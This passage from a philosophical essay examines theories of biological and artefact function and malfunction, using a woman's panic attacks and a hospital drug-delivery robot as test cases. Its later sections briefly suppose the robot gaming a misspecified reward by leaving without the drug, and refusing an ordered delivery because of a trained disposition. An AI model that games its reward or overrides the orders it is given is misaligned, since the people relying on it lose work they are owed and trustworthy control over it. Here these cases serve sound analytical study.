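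The reply seems good enough for hearts, though it leaves open how much resemblance is required. It is less satisfying for fear, because we know much less about the structure that a normal fear response has to share. This matters less in Ines's case, because her attacks began only in the spring, so her fear presumably once had the capacity it now lacks.

### Swampman

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while he is standing nearby. It destroys him and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. This "Swampman" walks out of the swamp and greets Davidson's friends as if he knew them. Davidson used the case to argue that thought and meaning depend on a causal history, but it is also a problem for selected-effect theories of function. Swampman's heart pumps blood, but because it has no ancestors, these theories imply that it has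 no function and that it wouldn't be malfunctioning if it stopped.

Millikan accepts this kind of result. She can say that biologists study creatures that evolved, and that a theory of what they study need not give intuitive verdicts about a creature made by lightning. This is a fair defence of a biological theory, but it doesn't help anyone using the theory to explain self-government. Suppose Swampman has a panic attack just like Ines's and turns back from his walk. If he is a human being, the human flourishing condition implies that he turned back autonomously, because nothing in him can malfunction. It also implies that he would still govern himself if he developed severe dementia, as long as he could form intentions. If he isn't a human being, the condition doesn't apply to him, and Buss needs another explanation of why he and Davidson, who are physically identical, differ in this way.

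Mossio and colleagues raise a related objection that doesn't depend on the lightning case. On selected-effect theories, we learn nothing about what a part now does for the organism by attributing a function to it. But when we ask whether something is interfering with Ines's decision, we seem to be asking about her present state.

### What is typical

Boorse, in *Health as a Theoretical Concept* (1977), defines a part's function statistically rather than historically, as what parts of its type typically contribute to survival and reproduction. A disease is an internal state that reduces some functional ability below the level typical of the species. Boorse holds that health, understood this way, is as free of value judgements as any other biological fact.

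A healthy baby can't walk, so Boorse compares each organism with a reference class, such as people of the same sex and age group, rather than with the whole species. By this standard, there is nothing wrong with Ines when she sees the rope, because most women of her age would sometimes make the same mistake. Frequent panic attacks are not typical, but to count as a disease they must also make her fear less effective than usual at helping her to survive and reproduce. They probably do, if they wear her out and keep her from seeing a doctor. But someone too frightened to go near a busy road may be slightly safer than her neighbours.

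A statistical standard has trouble with conditions that nearly everybody has. If a long war left most people with panic attacks, panic attacks would become typical and so count as normal. Boorse makes an exception for universal injuries from the environment, which would cover these panic attacks. But the only apparent reason for the exception is that we already believe such people are unwell.

The choice of reference class causes a deeper problem. Compared with other women who have panic disorder, Ines is typical. This is obviously the wrong comparison, but Boorse has to explain why without relying on the judgement that panic disorder is bad for people. Kingma (2007), in *What is it to be healthy?*, argues that Boorse can't defend his claim that empirical facts alone determine who is healthy. Boorse can reply that the members of a reference class must share a natural design, and that babies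 differ from adults in design, whereas people with panic disorder are adults in whom the usual design has gone wrong. This reply is plausible, but it relies on an idea of design close to the proper function that he meant to explain with statistics.

### Parts that keep the whole going

A candle flame helps to keep itself alight by vaporising the wax, drawing in oxygen and holding the temperature high enough for burning. Mossio and colleagues use this example to introduce systems whose activity maintains the conditions it depends on. They argue that such a system has a norm of its own, because it must behave in certain ways or cease to exist.

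The parts of a flame don't have functions, in their view, because they all contribute to the same single pattern. An organism is different, because it builds many structures that help to sustain it in different ways. On their organisational account, a type of trait has a function if and only if it meets three conditions:

- It contributes to maintaining the organisation of the system.
- That organisation helps to produce and maintain the trait.
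- The system produces various structures, each of which makes its own contribution.

The heart meets these conditions, because it pumps blood round the body and the body keeps the heart alive. Swampman's heart nearly meets them. Lightning produced it, but his body began to maintain it at once. On a strict reading of the second condition, his organs may not have functions until his body has rebuilt them.

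Ines's fear has a function on this account because it helps to keep her alive and her body sustains the nerves and glands involved. Being frightened by a rope doesn't change that. The panic attack, however, does nothing to keep her alive, so one might conclude, as with Cummins, that her fear has lost its function. The organisational theorist can answer that the definition applies to types of trait. Fear in general helps to maintain creatures organised as Ines is, and this sets a standard that her own fear can fail to meet. Saborido and Moreno develop an organisational account of malfunction that treats health as a value with a basis in biology.

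But survival is a low standard. Mossio and colleagues allow that an organism can sometimes compensate for a defective part by reorganising so that it no longer needs the part. If Ines works from home, has her food delivered and never goes out, she might keep herself going for decades. It is then hard to say what is still wrong with her in terms of self-maintenance alone. One could reply that an organism maintains a way of living and not just its existence, but then we need to know which ways of living count.

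The account also has difficulty explaining traits that serve an organism's offspring instead of the organism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Artiga and Martínez argue that the account must cover several generations to explain these traits, and that it then has the same historical structure as Wright's theory.

### What human beings do

Michael Thompson and Philippa Foot begin with sentences that describe a kind of living thing, such as Thompson's example, "The mayfly breeds shortly before dying." This sentence describes how mayflies live, or what Thompson calls their life form. It isn't a statistical claim, since it is true even though most mayflies die without breeding.

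In *Natural Goodness* (2001), Foot derives standards from descriptions of this kind. Wolves feed themselves by hunting in packs, so a wolf that eats with the pack but takes no part in the hunt is defective. Only features that play some part in how members of a species live give rise to standards. Foot distinguishes this sense of "function" from the evolutionary one because she is asking what a feature does in the life of a species now, not how the species came to have it.

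The human life form includes fearing what seems to threaten us and making mistakes in bad light. Ines fits this description when she turns back from what looks like a snake. But terror several times a week that corresponds to nothing around her has no part in how human beings manage their lives, so it is a defect.

The main problem is finding out which descriptions are true. "Human beings seek company" sounds as plausible as "wolves hunt in packs", but it would imply that something is wrong with an autistic woman who would rather stay in with her timetables. If we reject the description because she is living well, we are relying on a judgement about what is good for people. A biologist would presumably appeal to selection or statistics to decide, which brings back the problems with those. Swampman is also a problem, because it isn't clear that a creature with no parents belongs to any life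 form.

### Working as selected and living well

Buss's notion of basic needs fits best with life-form norms. On Taylor's reading, basic needs are what someone needs for a minimally decent human life, and that depends on how human beings live. It doesn't follow from what helped their ancestors to reproduce, from what is common or from what keeps a body alive.

The difference affects who counts as autonomous. Suppose biologists discovered that natural selection had favoured panic attacks as frequent as Ines's because they helped people avoid predators. By the selected-effect standard, her fear would be working properly, and her decision to turn back would be autonomous. But she would still be unable to visit her sister, and her doctor would have just as much reason to treat her. It is hard to believe that a discovery about evolutionary history could show that she had been governing herself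 all along.

A trait can also fail to do what it was selected for without making someone's life worse. Perhaps natural selection favoured a desire for children, and in some women the mechanism that produces this desire doesn't work. If Buss adopted the selected-effect standard, she would have to say that a woman who stays childless for this reason does not do so autonomously, however happy she is. Foot treats the inability to reproduce as a defect but denies that choosing not to have children must be one, because what is good for human beings differs from what is good for plants and animals.

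*Survival, reproduction, and functional efficiency* discusses hereditary breast and ovarian cancer syndrome, which makes these cancers much more likely. If we measure a trait's contribution by biological fitness, the syndrome isn't a disorder, presumably because the cancers often come too late to affect how many children a woman has. Boorse could use another measure, but according to the article, it is unclear how he could do this and still keep value judgements out of his theory.

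If Buss relies on life-form norms, she can't keep value judgements out of her account, because somebody must judge what a decent human life requires. This is less of a disadvantage if Kingma is right that Boorse's theory also depends on value judgements.

Life-form norms and basic needs still don't always match. Human beings usually give birth in pain, so labour pain is not a defect by the life-form standard, however urgently the woman needs relief. Buss would then have to accept that the woman acts autonomously when she snaps at her midwife.

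## How designed objects have functions and malfunction

It is usually easier to say what a corkscrew is supposed to do than what fear is supposed to do, because somebody designed the corkscrew and wanted it to open bottles. But what the designer wanted doesn't settle every case. Suppose Hana keeps three things in her workshop:

- A jar opener that she built from an old drill because arthritis has weakened her grip. It is the only one of its kind, and so far it has slipped on every lid.
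- A brick that she uses to hold the door open.
- A feng shui mirror that she bought to deflect qi, a supposed energy, away from the house.

Most people would say that a jar opener is for opening jars, even if it has never opened one. They would be less sure that a brick used as a doorstop is for holding doors open. A mirror hung to deflect qi seems to be for that purpose, though no mirror can do it. Beth Preston calls deflecting qi a phantom function, one that people associate with a kind of artefact even though nothing built that way could perform it.

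### The maker's intention

On the simplest theory, an artefact's function is whatever its maker intended it to do. Baker (2009), in *The Metaphysics of Malfunction*, holds that every artefact has an intended function, and that nothing would be a carburettor in a world without intentional activity. On this view, the opener has its function as soon as Hana builds it, which is the natural answer. The brick's maker presumably intended it for walls, so holding the door open is just a use Hana has found for it. Baker's treatment of amulets also applies to the mirror. People intend an amulet to protect its user and harm her enemies, so that is its function, even if the laws of nature make this impossible.

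But a designer can intend an object to do almost anything. In *The (Alleged) Inherent Normativity of Technological Explanations*, de Ridder (2006) imagines a mad designer who tries to build a spacecraft out of matchsticks. The designer's sincerity does not make the result a spacecraft. It seems to matter whether there was ever any reason to think it could fly.

### Use plans

The ICE theory of Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas (the letters stand for the intentional, causal-role and evolutionary theories it combines) adds a requirement about evidence. Its central notion is a use plan, a series of actions for reaching some practical goal, at least one of which involves handling the object. The plan for Hana's opener might be to clamp the jar, lower the grip onto the lid and press the switch. As de Ridder states the theory, someone justifiably ascribes a function to an object, relative to a use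 plan, if and only if:

- (I) she believes that the object has the relevant capacity when someone carries out the plan, and that any success of the plan is partly due to this capacity;
- (C) she can justify both beliefs, for instance by a test, an engineering explanation or what it says on the packaging;
- (E) the people who developed the plan deliberately chose the object for this capacity and deliberately communicated the plan to others.

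The matchstick spacecraft fails the second condition. Hana's opener can meet it, because her belief must be justified but needn't be true, and she may have calculated the forces carefully before she built it. The third condition raises a slight problem, because read literally it implies that nobody can ascribe a function to the opener until she has told someone else how to use it. The brick can acquire a function more easily on this theory than on Baker's, because users can invent their own plans. Once Hana has seen that the brick holds the door and has told her family, she can ascribe that function to it.

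Whether someone can ascribe a function to the mirror depends on her evidence. Testimony is often enough for ordinary users, so a customer with good reason to trust the shopkeeper may be justified in saying that the mirror is for deflecting qi, while a physicist is not. This is a reasonable account of when people are entitled to say what things are for, but one may still want to know what the mirror *is* for. Vaccari makes a similar but more general complaint about the Dual Nature research programme, from which the ICE theory came. He argues that the programme helps us understand how people design and use artefacts, but that its concern with ascriptions and justified beliefs leaves it without a persuasive account of what artefacts are.

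Known malfunctions cause a further problem. Suppose a practical joker has removed the microphone from your phone. Once you find out, you no longer justifiably believe that you can make calls with it. By the first condition, you can then no longer say that the phone is for making calls, though it obviously still is. De Ridder therefore amends the condition, so that you need only believe that the phone has *or should have* the capacity. He bases this "should" on what competent designers justifiably believed about the phone and told other people. Basing it on the phone's function would be circular, because the function was supposed to tell us what the phone should do. In *Malfunctioning*, Houkes and Vermaas (2010) themselves conclude that their theory of using and designing, rather than their theory of functions, largely accounts for malfunction.

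### Copying and inheritance

People who make spoons today mostly copy earlier spoons, and they can do this without thinking hard about what a spoon is for. On the evolutionary theory of artefacts, which Preston did most to develop, an artefact's proper function is the effect that explains why people reproduced earlier examples of its type. This theory is the counterpart of the selected-effect theory of hearts. MacIntyre (2015), in *Material Culture and Technological Determinism*, describes a similar process that can happen without design. People use a footpath because it is an easy way to get somewhere, and their walking keeps it clear, though hardly any of them intend to maintain it.

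Hana's opener has no predecessors, so on this theory it has no proper function. Preston accepts this about novel prototypes, although she allows that they can have functions in Cummins's sense, by contributing to some capacity of a larger system. An opener that always slips makes no such contribution, so it would have no function in either sense. This is hard to believe, since Hana seems right to say that it isn't doing what it is supposed to. The brick doesn't have the function of holding doors either, but that could change. Manufacturers first made pipe cleaners for cleaning pipes, and now make many for children's crafts. If builders' merchants began to order more bricks because people kept buying them as doorstops, some bricks would come to have the function of holding doors.

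The mirror is a problem because no feng shui mirror has ever deflected qi, so this effect can't explain why people kept making them. Preston concluded that such cases refute the evolutionary theory, and she proposed a new criterion under which phantom functions can be proper functions. Roughly, the mirrors' proper function depends on what people have used them for and how this use has kept them in production, whether or not they work. Holm (2017), in *The Problem of Phantom Functions*, objects that this criterion can't explain why a proper function is a purpose and a standard. He also argues that it is inconsistent with Preston's own account of how copies of a new prototype acquire their functions. The first objection seems fair, because it isn't obvious why the mirrors should count as failing at something just because people hang them up to deflect qi.

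*Phantom Functions and the Evolutionary Theory of Artefact Proper Function* defends the original theory and argues that it can account for these cases. One such account could say that the mirrors are for reassurance, which they do provide and which keeps people buying them. Kathrin Koslicki and Olivier Massin have proposed something similar for amulets, which they credit with a "placebo capacity" to satisfy a believer's desire subjectively. Toyoshima and Jansen, in *Malfunctioning Artifacts*, use this idea to suggest that an amulet may have no function of dispelling evil spirits and so can't malfunction by failing to dispel them. But this would mean that Hana's mirror works perfectly as long as it comforts her, even though comfort isn't what she thought she was paying for.

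Artefacts can also have derived functions, which Millikan attributes to things like learned fears. On her view, natural selection favoured the human capacity to form intentions because people who form them tend to bring about what they intend. Each intention therefore has the function of getting itself fulfilled, and an object made to fulfil it inherits that function. This gives the opener a function without requiring predecessors, because the relevant history is that of Hana's mind. The brick gets no function this way because her intention didn't produce it. The mirror can inherit the function of deflecting qi from its maker's intention, and Millikan can add that purposes often go unfulfilled, although a purpose that nothing could ever fulfil is an extreme case.

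Millikan's theory also allows the matchstick spacecraft to have a function. Its own odd consequence is that a jar opener built by Swampman would have no function, because his capacity to form intentions has no evolutionary history.

The delivery robot is an easier case than any of these. Its designers meant it to carry drugs, they presumably had evidence that it could, and hospitals probably bought earlier models because those models carried drugs. Its function is therefore the same under all the theories, and the remaining question is which of its failures are malfunctions.

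### Baker's definition of malfunction

On Baker's definition, an event is a malfunction of an artefact if and only if:

- (a) it is a failure to perform the artefact's intended function, and this function is one that it is physically possible to perform; and
- (b) it occurs when a competent operator is trying to use the artefact for this function, in the conditions its design allows for.

The first part of clause (a) leaves out some things that we would normally call malfunctions. *On malfunctioning software* (Floridi, Fresco and Primiero, 2014) describes a real film camera that performed its function, taking good pictures, but overheated when turned on and might burn the user, and calls this misfunction rather than dysfunction. An individual artefact dysfunctions if it is less reliable or less effective at its function than one can justifiably expect for its type, like a starter motor with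 missing teeth or a cracked windscreen wiper. It misfunctions if using it has side effects that give people a reason not to use it and that normal examples of the type don't have. Unlike dysfunction, misfunction can affect a whole type. For example, one type of oven had no adequate heat shield underneath and tended to scorch the kitchen floor, while comparable ovens did not.

One could try to save Baker's clause by saying that a camera's function is to take pictures *without burning anyone*. Floridi and colleagues reply that the list of harms to exclude would be endless. They instead treat the absence of burns as a constraint on how the camera should perform its function.

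Baker added the second part of clause (a) to exclude perpetual motion machines and amulets, which fail every time but don't seem to malfunction. But no reading of "possible" in this clause seems to give all the results she wants. If the function must be possible for the object in its present state, a drill with a burnt-out motor isn't malfunctioning, because it can't drill. Perhaps Baker means that the laws of nature must allow *something* to perform the function. But they allow space travel, so the matchstick spacecraft would malfunction whenever a trained astronaut tried to launch it. We might ask instead whether the function is possible for an object of that design. This excludes the matchsticks, but it also excludes a key whose designer chose a metal so soft that it bends in every lock, and Baker lists poorly chosen materials among the sources of malfunction.

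Clause (b) excludes a car that won't start because it has no petrol, and a computer that does nothing useful for a two-year-old. It also implies that nothing malfunctions unless somebody is trying to use it. Toyoshima and Jansen report Jansen's distinction between having a malfunction and malfunctioning. By this distinction, a car with a fuel-soaked ignition plug *has a malfunction* all night in the garage, but *is malfunctioning* only when someone tries to start it and fails. Baker defines only malfunctioning. Her clause also doesn't quite fit machines with operational autonomy, since a robot on a scheduled night round may have no operator at the time. Presumably we could count the hospital as the operator, because it set the schedule.

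### Reasons not to use a thing

In *The normativity of artefacts*, Franssen analyses malfunction in terms of the reasons it gives users. To say that a drill is malfunctioning is to say that it has features that give a person a reason not to use it for drilling. This need not be a reason against using it for anything else. A burnt-out iron, for example, still makes a good paperweight. The reason also need not be conclusive. A bank robber whose gun has jammed may still be able to use it to threaten people.

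Floridi and colleagues object that every petrol car pollutes, which is a reason not to drive it, but a car isn't malfunctioning just because it pollutes. Counting only decisive reasons wouldn't help, because a car with a horrible squeal is malfunctioning even if its owner sensibly goes on driving it. They suggest that what matters is whether the bad effect is avoidable. Cars don't have to squeal, but burning petrol always produces exhaust. This implies that as clean cars become cheap and common, pollution may come to count as a misfunction, even though the old cars haven't changed.

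A sugar cube also has features that give you a reason not to use it for flying to Dublin. To avoid calling it a malfunctioning aeroplane, Franssen requires that a malfunctioning drill, for example, be a drill by design. Hana's brick was not designed as a doorstop, so if it slides and the door slams, it works badly as a doorstop but does not malfunction. Toyoshima and Jansen, however, allow that things like her brick can malfunction. They would say this even of a pebble that fails to hold down paper in a very strong gust of wind. But nothing is wrong with the pebble, so it seems better to blame the wind.

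A malfunctioning drill must be a drill by design, but Toyoshima and Jansen report two answers to whether it is still a drill, both of which Jespersen and Carrara have examined. On the subsective reading it is still a drill, as a red drill is, while on the privative reading it isn't one, much as a fake diamond isn't a diamond. On either reading, it has lost the disposition to work as a drill.

On the privative reading, a broken drill is no longer a drill, but it is still supposed to drill because somebody designed and made it for drilling. The reading therefore need not lead to Davies's problem about hearts, which is to explain why something is supposed to perform a kind's function when it no longer belongs to that kind. The choice between the readings may therefore matter less than it seems. Toyoshima and Jansen suggest that it depends largely on how we define the kind, and that to decide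 whether a smartphone that can't make calls is still a smartphone, we may first have to decide whether smartphones are telephones. Baker thinks there is no sharp line between a broken hammer and something that isn't a hammer.

### Whether software can malfunction

Floridi and colleagues argue that software can't malfunction in the way that other artefacts do, because programs don't wear out as drills do. Two copies of a program contain the same instructions, so neither can be less reliable than the other unless the hardware is faulty. A copy therefore can't dysfunction, which would require it to fall below the standard of its type. It also can't misfunction by itself, because there are no normal copies without the side effect. In 2008, an update to the online game EVE Online stopped several thousand computers from starting because it used a file with the same name as one that the operating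 system needed. Every copy of the update had this flaw, which Floridi and colleagues trace to the design.

A whole type of software can misfunction, but only in comparison with another. Suppose a word processor restarts whenever someone indents text after switching to a right-to-left language, and a rival program does the same job without restarting. The first program then misfunctions relative to the second. But Floridi and colleagues think this is a loose way of talking, since the problem is always an error in the design or specification.

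They apply the same reasoning to a programmer who means to multiply two numbers but types a plus sign by mistake. In their view, the program doesn't malfunction, because it adds correctly and we should judge each copy as an adding program. This seems to replace what the programmer wanted with what she wrote. By the same reasoning, Hana's opener would be a good device for slipping on lids. They wouldn't say that, but they do hold that a badly designed ballpoint pen isn't dysfunctioning if it writes as poorly as every other pen of its type. Baker, however, counts defective design as a source of malfunction, citing the Ford Pinto, whose petrol tank could explode on impact. Part of the disagreement is therefore only about whether to call bad design a "malfunction".

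De Haas and Houkes (2025), in *Can't Software Malfunction?*, reply that the argument that software cannot malfunction depends on the false assumptions that software engineers completely control what a machine does and that software is a self-contained unit. Modern programs are too complex for anyone to be sure of finding every fault, and many other people's work affects how a program runs. Its performance can therefore get worse without a hardware failure or a design error. For example, a hospital robot might get stuck on the second floor after an update to the lift software, even though the robot's navigation program and the lift software both meet their specifications and the update caused no trouble in any other building.

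Floridi and colleagues also consider failures that start in other software. If a compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, mistranslates a correct program, they attribute the failure to the compiler. But this works only if some component is at fault, and according to de Haas and Houkes, there is generally no single clear answer to what failed, why, and who could have anticipated it. In *Miscomputation*, Fresco and Primiero (2013) classify the ways a computation can go wrong and treat malfunction in the ordinary sense as only one of them.

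### Fault and Design failure

The robot in Fault malfunctions on almost any of these accounts. Its memory module is less reliable than other modules of the same type, and this makes the robot less reliable than others of its model, so both dysfunction. Baker's definition also applies, because delivering amoxicillin is physically possible, the nurse is competent, and the robot's designers had an ordinary ward in mind. According to Floridi and colleagues, the program isn't malfunctioning, because the same program with a sound module would have delivered the drug. This seems right, since the robot's way of producing the scores was sound even though the scores were wrong.

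Design failure is more contentious. Baker's two clauses apply to it just as well as to Fault, since the robot fails to deliver when a competent nurse sends it to an ordinary ward. For Floridi and colleagues, the robot isn't dysfunctioning as an example of its model, because every robot of that model would have stayed at the dock. But they allow comparisons at different levels: if every camera of a certain model failed to take pictures, one could still call the model dysfunctional as a *camera*. In the same way, this model may be dysfunctional as a delivery robot. The rule about alarms keeps the robot away from fires, as intended, but it also has an unwanted effect that better wording would have avoided. The rule therefore misfunctions, in the loose sense that applies to types of software.

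Franssen's analysis is less helpful for separating the two cases, because on this ward the nurse has a reason not to use the robot in either. The cases differ in that the robot has departed from its design in Fault but not in Design failure. That is a good reason to reserve "malfunction" for Fault, even though Baker's broader usage is natural.

In both cases, the robot falls short of a standard that other people set. The hospital wanted drugs on the ward, and the patient may suffer without them, but sitting at the dock doesn't leave any need of the robot's own unmet. On Taylor's reading of Buss, by contrast, a person's malfunction prevents her from meeting her own basic needs. Artefacts can even have functions that destroy them. A fuse is supposed to melt when the current gets too high, and one that doesn't has malfunctioned. We can know this without supposing that anything is good for the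 fuse.

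## Whether training or self-maintenance gives a machine functions of its own

Nobody at the manufacturer intended the robot in Learned refusal to withhold drugs from patients with recorded allergies. If the robot is nevertheless supposed to withhold them, that standard must come from something other than its makers' intentions. Training is the obvious candidate because it produced the disposition. A machine might also acquire standards by having to maintain itself, as organisms arguably do.

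### Functions without reproduction

The traditional selected-effect theory applies to things that leave copies, such as hearts, so it doesn't directly cover a single connection between two brain cells, which may last for years but never reproduces. Garson (2016), in *A generalized selected effects theory of function*, extends the theory to such cases. On his version, a trait's function is the activity that contributed to its being reproduced *or retained* over alternatives within a population.

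His main example comes from 1960s experiments on kittens. If a kitten grows up with one eye covered, most cells in its visual cortex come to respond only to the other eye. Disuse alone can't explain this, because a kitten with both eyes covered keeps the normal number of cells that respond to both. The connections from the open eye must therefore be displacing the others. Garson concludes that the surviving connections have the function of carrying visual information, since that is why they survived. He thinks trial-and-error learning creates functions too, as when a baby finds that a piercing cry brings its father and goes on crying that way.

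Garson argues that anyone who accepts the traditional theory should accept his. He considers it arbitrary to require reproduction, because retention explains why a trait exists, separates functions from lucky accidents and allows for malfunction just as well.

One objection to Garson's theory is that it gives functions to rocks. Soft rocks on a beach wear away and hard ones remain, but hardness isn't *for* resisting the waves. Garson first replied that the rocks are not a population, because they don't affect each other's chances of lasting. His critics then imagined rocks that do affect each other's chances, in a pile, a rockfall and a rock tumbler. In *Functions and Populations*, Garson (2024) requires the members of a population to be of the same type and to affect each other's prospects by using common resources. Two mice running for one food pellet meet this requirement, but rocks in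 a tumbler don't, because they don't use any resources.

### Whether adjusting weights counts as retention

The part of the robot that learns is a network of simple units, and numbers called weights determine how strongly each unit affects the next. The standard way to train such a network is gradient descent, which *The New Associationism* (2026) describes as finding the small changes to the weights that would most reduce the network's errors, making them, and repeating this many times.

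Several authors regard training as a kind of selection. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) compares it to artificial selection and holds that a configuration of weights gets its function from its role in reducing error. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) treats the random initial weights as the variation and gradient descent as a highly directed selective force. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) holds that there is little harm in counting gradient descent as selection, even though the gradient steers the changes, whereas natural selection works on random variation. It compares this biased search to selective breeding.

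Garson's theory has more trouble with the lack of rivals. Training usually involves one network, and when a weight goes from 0.31 to 0.32, no competitor disappears. Garson discusses a similar process in the brain, Hebb's rule, by which a connection between two cells grows stronger when one frequently activates the other. He denies that this alone can create new functions, because nothing is being selected.

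But Hebb's rule strengthens a connection regardless of the result, while gradient descent changes a weight because of the effect on the network's errors. We can therefore explain a weight's value by what it does, distinguish this from its side effects, and say that a damaged network is failing. Garson used the same three considerations to argue that insisting on copying is arbitrary. They seem to make insisting on competition arbitrary too, unless competition is the only way to exclude the rocks.

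Requiring selection among rivals is probably not the only way to avoid giving rocks functions, because rocks don't learn from feedback either. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) applies the philosopher Nicholas Shea's list of three processes that can set standards of success: natural selection, contributing to a system's own persistence, and learning from feedback. On this list, training can set such standards without a population of rivals. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, likewise argues that learning can ground norms as selection does, because training preserves combinations of weights that have the right effects and modifies those that don't.

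Garson could more easily accept that the robot has functions of its own if it learned by reinforcement. In this kind of training, a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat those that led to high rewards. When a nurse orders a drug to which the patient is allergic, the robot can deliver it or withhold it, but not both. The two dispositions therefore compete for the same occasions, much as the kitten's connections compete for the same cell. This is trial-and-error learning, which Garson already accepts as a source of functions. He offers his theory only for biology, so he needn't extend it to robots, but it gives no obvious reason to treat the same process differently in a machine.

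Although the makers decide what to reward, their wishes don't set the standard, because training retains whatever the reward in fact favoured. If the makers wanted fast deliveries but measured how soon the robot left the pharmacy, it might learn to leave at once without the drug. Leaving at once would then be a trained function that nobody wanted. Garson makes the general point that human choices can play a part in how a trait gets its function, even though the function doesn't consist in anyone's attitudes.

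A trained function can therefore conflict with one that the makers intended. Garson accepts that functions can conflict even within an organism. The brain's reward system may have an evolved function of pursuing things like food and sex and, in someone who uses cocaine, a learned function of pursuing cocaine instead of them. This example is awkward for a proper-function account of autonomy, because if pursuing the drug is now a function of the addict's reward system, then by that standard the system isn't malfunctioning when she takes it. Anyone who measures autonomy by function but thinks that addiction takes it away must therefore explain why the evolved function has priority over the learned one. A natural answer is that the evolved function serves the addict's needs.

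### Two functions that nearly coincide

Jerry Fodor objected that selection often fails to determine what a trait is for. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) recounts a version in which all flies, and only flies, are small, dark flying things. An animal does equally well by catching flies or by catching small, dark flying things, so its evolutionary history doesn't seem to settle which of these is its function.

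The robot's training could leave a similar question open. Imagine that it learned from 1,000 practice runs, each an order for one drug. On 990 of them the drug was safe, so a robot following the rule "deliver what is ordered" would have done the same as one following the rule "deliver what is safe". On the other ten, the patient's record showed an allergy to the drug. If each rewarded run earns one point, the totals depend on what the makers' scoring program rewarded in those ten runs:

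| Rewarded in the ten allergy runs | Total for always delivering | Total for withholding when the record shows an allergy |
|---|---|---|
| Delivering | 1,000 | 990 |
| Withholding | 990 | 1,000 |
| Neither | 990 | 990 |

If the program rewarded delivering, training favoured the rule "deliver what is ordered". The robot might still learn to withhold drugs, because withholding loses it only one per cent of the points and training doesn't always find the best policy. Its disposition to withhold would then have no function. When the robot stayed at the dock, its own condition would have kept it from doing what training had selected it to do, which by this standard makes Learned refusal a malfunction.

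If the program rewarded withholding, however, the robot did what it was supposed to do, and it would have malfunctioned if it had delivered the amoxicillin. This could happen if the makers based the points on the health of simulated patients and didn't notice what this implied about allergies. The disposition to withhold would then exist because it kept dangerous drugs away from those patients. The 990 ordinary runs don't outweigh the ten in determining what this disposition is for, because it made no difference in them. They only explain why the robot delivers drugs when there is no allergy.

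If the program rewarded neither, perhaps because the simulation stopped whenever an allergy came up, the two rules earned the same number of points. The disposition must have come from something else, such as an earlier exercise in which red marks on a record had another meaning. Learned refusal is a failure if the robot's function is to deliver what is ordered, but not if it is to deliver what is safe. The 1,000 runs give no reason to prefer either description of its function.

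Even when the program rewarded withholding, the robot's function could still be described as either "withhold what is unsafe" or "withhold what is recorded as unsafe". The two descriptions coincide on every run if the records were always right. But suppose this morning's patient has outgrown her allergy and nobody has updated her record. The robot then did what it was supposed to do under the second description but not under the first. Its failure under the first wouldn't be a malfunction, however, because the error is in the record rather than the robot.

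A similar problem arises for language models, most of which first learn by predicting missing words. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) doubts that this could give a model a function that concerns the world and not just text. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) looks for such functions elsewhere, including in later training on people's judgements of a model's answers. A robot trained to move drugs around a hospital does affect patients, but this helps with the problem only if the reward depends on how the patients fare. If the program that gives the reward only checks the record, the robot has been selected for agreeing with the record.

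Experiments that distinguish between the candidate rules can show which rule the robot follows, but not which rule it is supposed to follow. If training rewarded a robot for delivering drugs but it withholds them, it would withhold them in every experiment, and each time it would be failing by the training standard.

### Machines that keep themselves going

Swimming towards glucose is good for a bacterium because it needs glucose to survive. Enactivists, who understand cognition as a body's active engagement with its surroundings, think that norms come from this kind of self-maintenance. *I Act Therefore I Live?* (Tomczyk 2024) traces the idea to Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who called a system "autopoietic" if its processes continually produce the components that carry them out, and thereby mark the system off from its surroundings. Their view resembles the organisational account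 of function, but enactivists use it mainly to explain how a whole system can act well or badly.

Ezequiel Di Paolo argues that self-production isn't enough for autonomy, because a system might produce itself without being able to respond to threats. An autonomous agent must also be adaptive, meaning it can regulate its behaviour to keep itself in existence. It does so in precarious circumstances, where its processes would run down without each other's support. With Xabier Barandiaran and Marieke Rohde, he proposes that an agent must be a distinct individual, be the source of its own activity, and regulate this activity by norms. On the enactivist view, these norms must come from the agent itself.

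A robot that drives to its charger when its battery is low meets some of these requirements. It sets off without being told to, and the trip helps to keep it running. But a factory made its parts, and a programmer decided how low the battery should get before it turns back. If the battery does run out, the robot simply stops, and somebody can charge it next month and find it much as it was. A bacterium whose chemistry stops at room temperature soon falls apart. (People can freeze bacteria and revive them later, so being able to survive a pause can't disqualify a machine by itself.)

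A robot that replaces its own faulty memory modules comes closer to having functions of its own. Its repair arm helps to preserve the system that keeps the arm working, so if the arm seized up, the robot would be failing by a standard that doesn't depend on what anybody wants from it. The robot relies on a factory for spare parts, but organisms also maintain themselves while needing things they can't make, as humans need vitamin C. A machine that built its own spares, and the tools for building them, would be more like a bacterium than one supplied with spares. Tomczyk largely sets aside wholly artificial systems, but she suggests that one could meet the conditions for autonomy without being biologically alive.

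Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, argue that current AI systems lack even the basic agency of a bacterium, partly because they optimise objectives that people specified in advance. The contrast is unconvincing, because the bacterium didn't choose its goal of survival either. It also fits Learned refusal badly, since nobody specified the robot's disposition. A better reason is that the bacterium's continued existence depends directly on how well it regulates itself. A network doesn't keep itself in existence by performing well, even though developers may delete one that performs badly. Formosa and colleagues also compare AI systems to people brought up under oppression, because training imposes values on the systems from outside. That comparison concerns whether training is a form of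 manipulation, which is a separate question from whether a machine has norms.

Even if the delivery robot maintained itself well enough to have norms of this kind, they would have little to do with delivering drugs. In Fault, the bad memory module keeps the robot at its dock, where it is fully charged and safe from falls. The module may still be malfunctioning, if the robot's memory normally helps to keep it going, but staying at the dock this morning is a good way for the robot to preserve itself. In Learned refusal, withholding the amoxicillin makes no difference to the robot's survival, unless the hospital scraps robots that refuse orders. So these norms would belong to the robot, but we couldn't use them to show that its decision in Fault had gone wrong, or to judge whether it was right to refuse in Learned refusal.

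### Whether anything can be good for a machine

Buss's standard of malfunction depends on basic needs. A being can have such needs only if it has what philosophers call a good of its own, meaning that things can go well or badly for it and not just for the people who use it.

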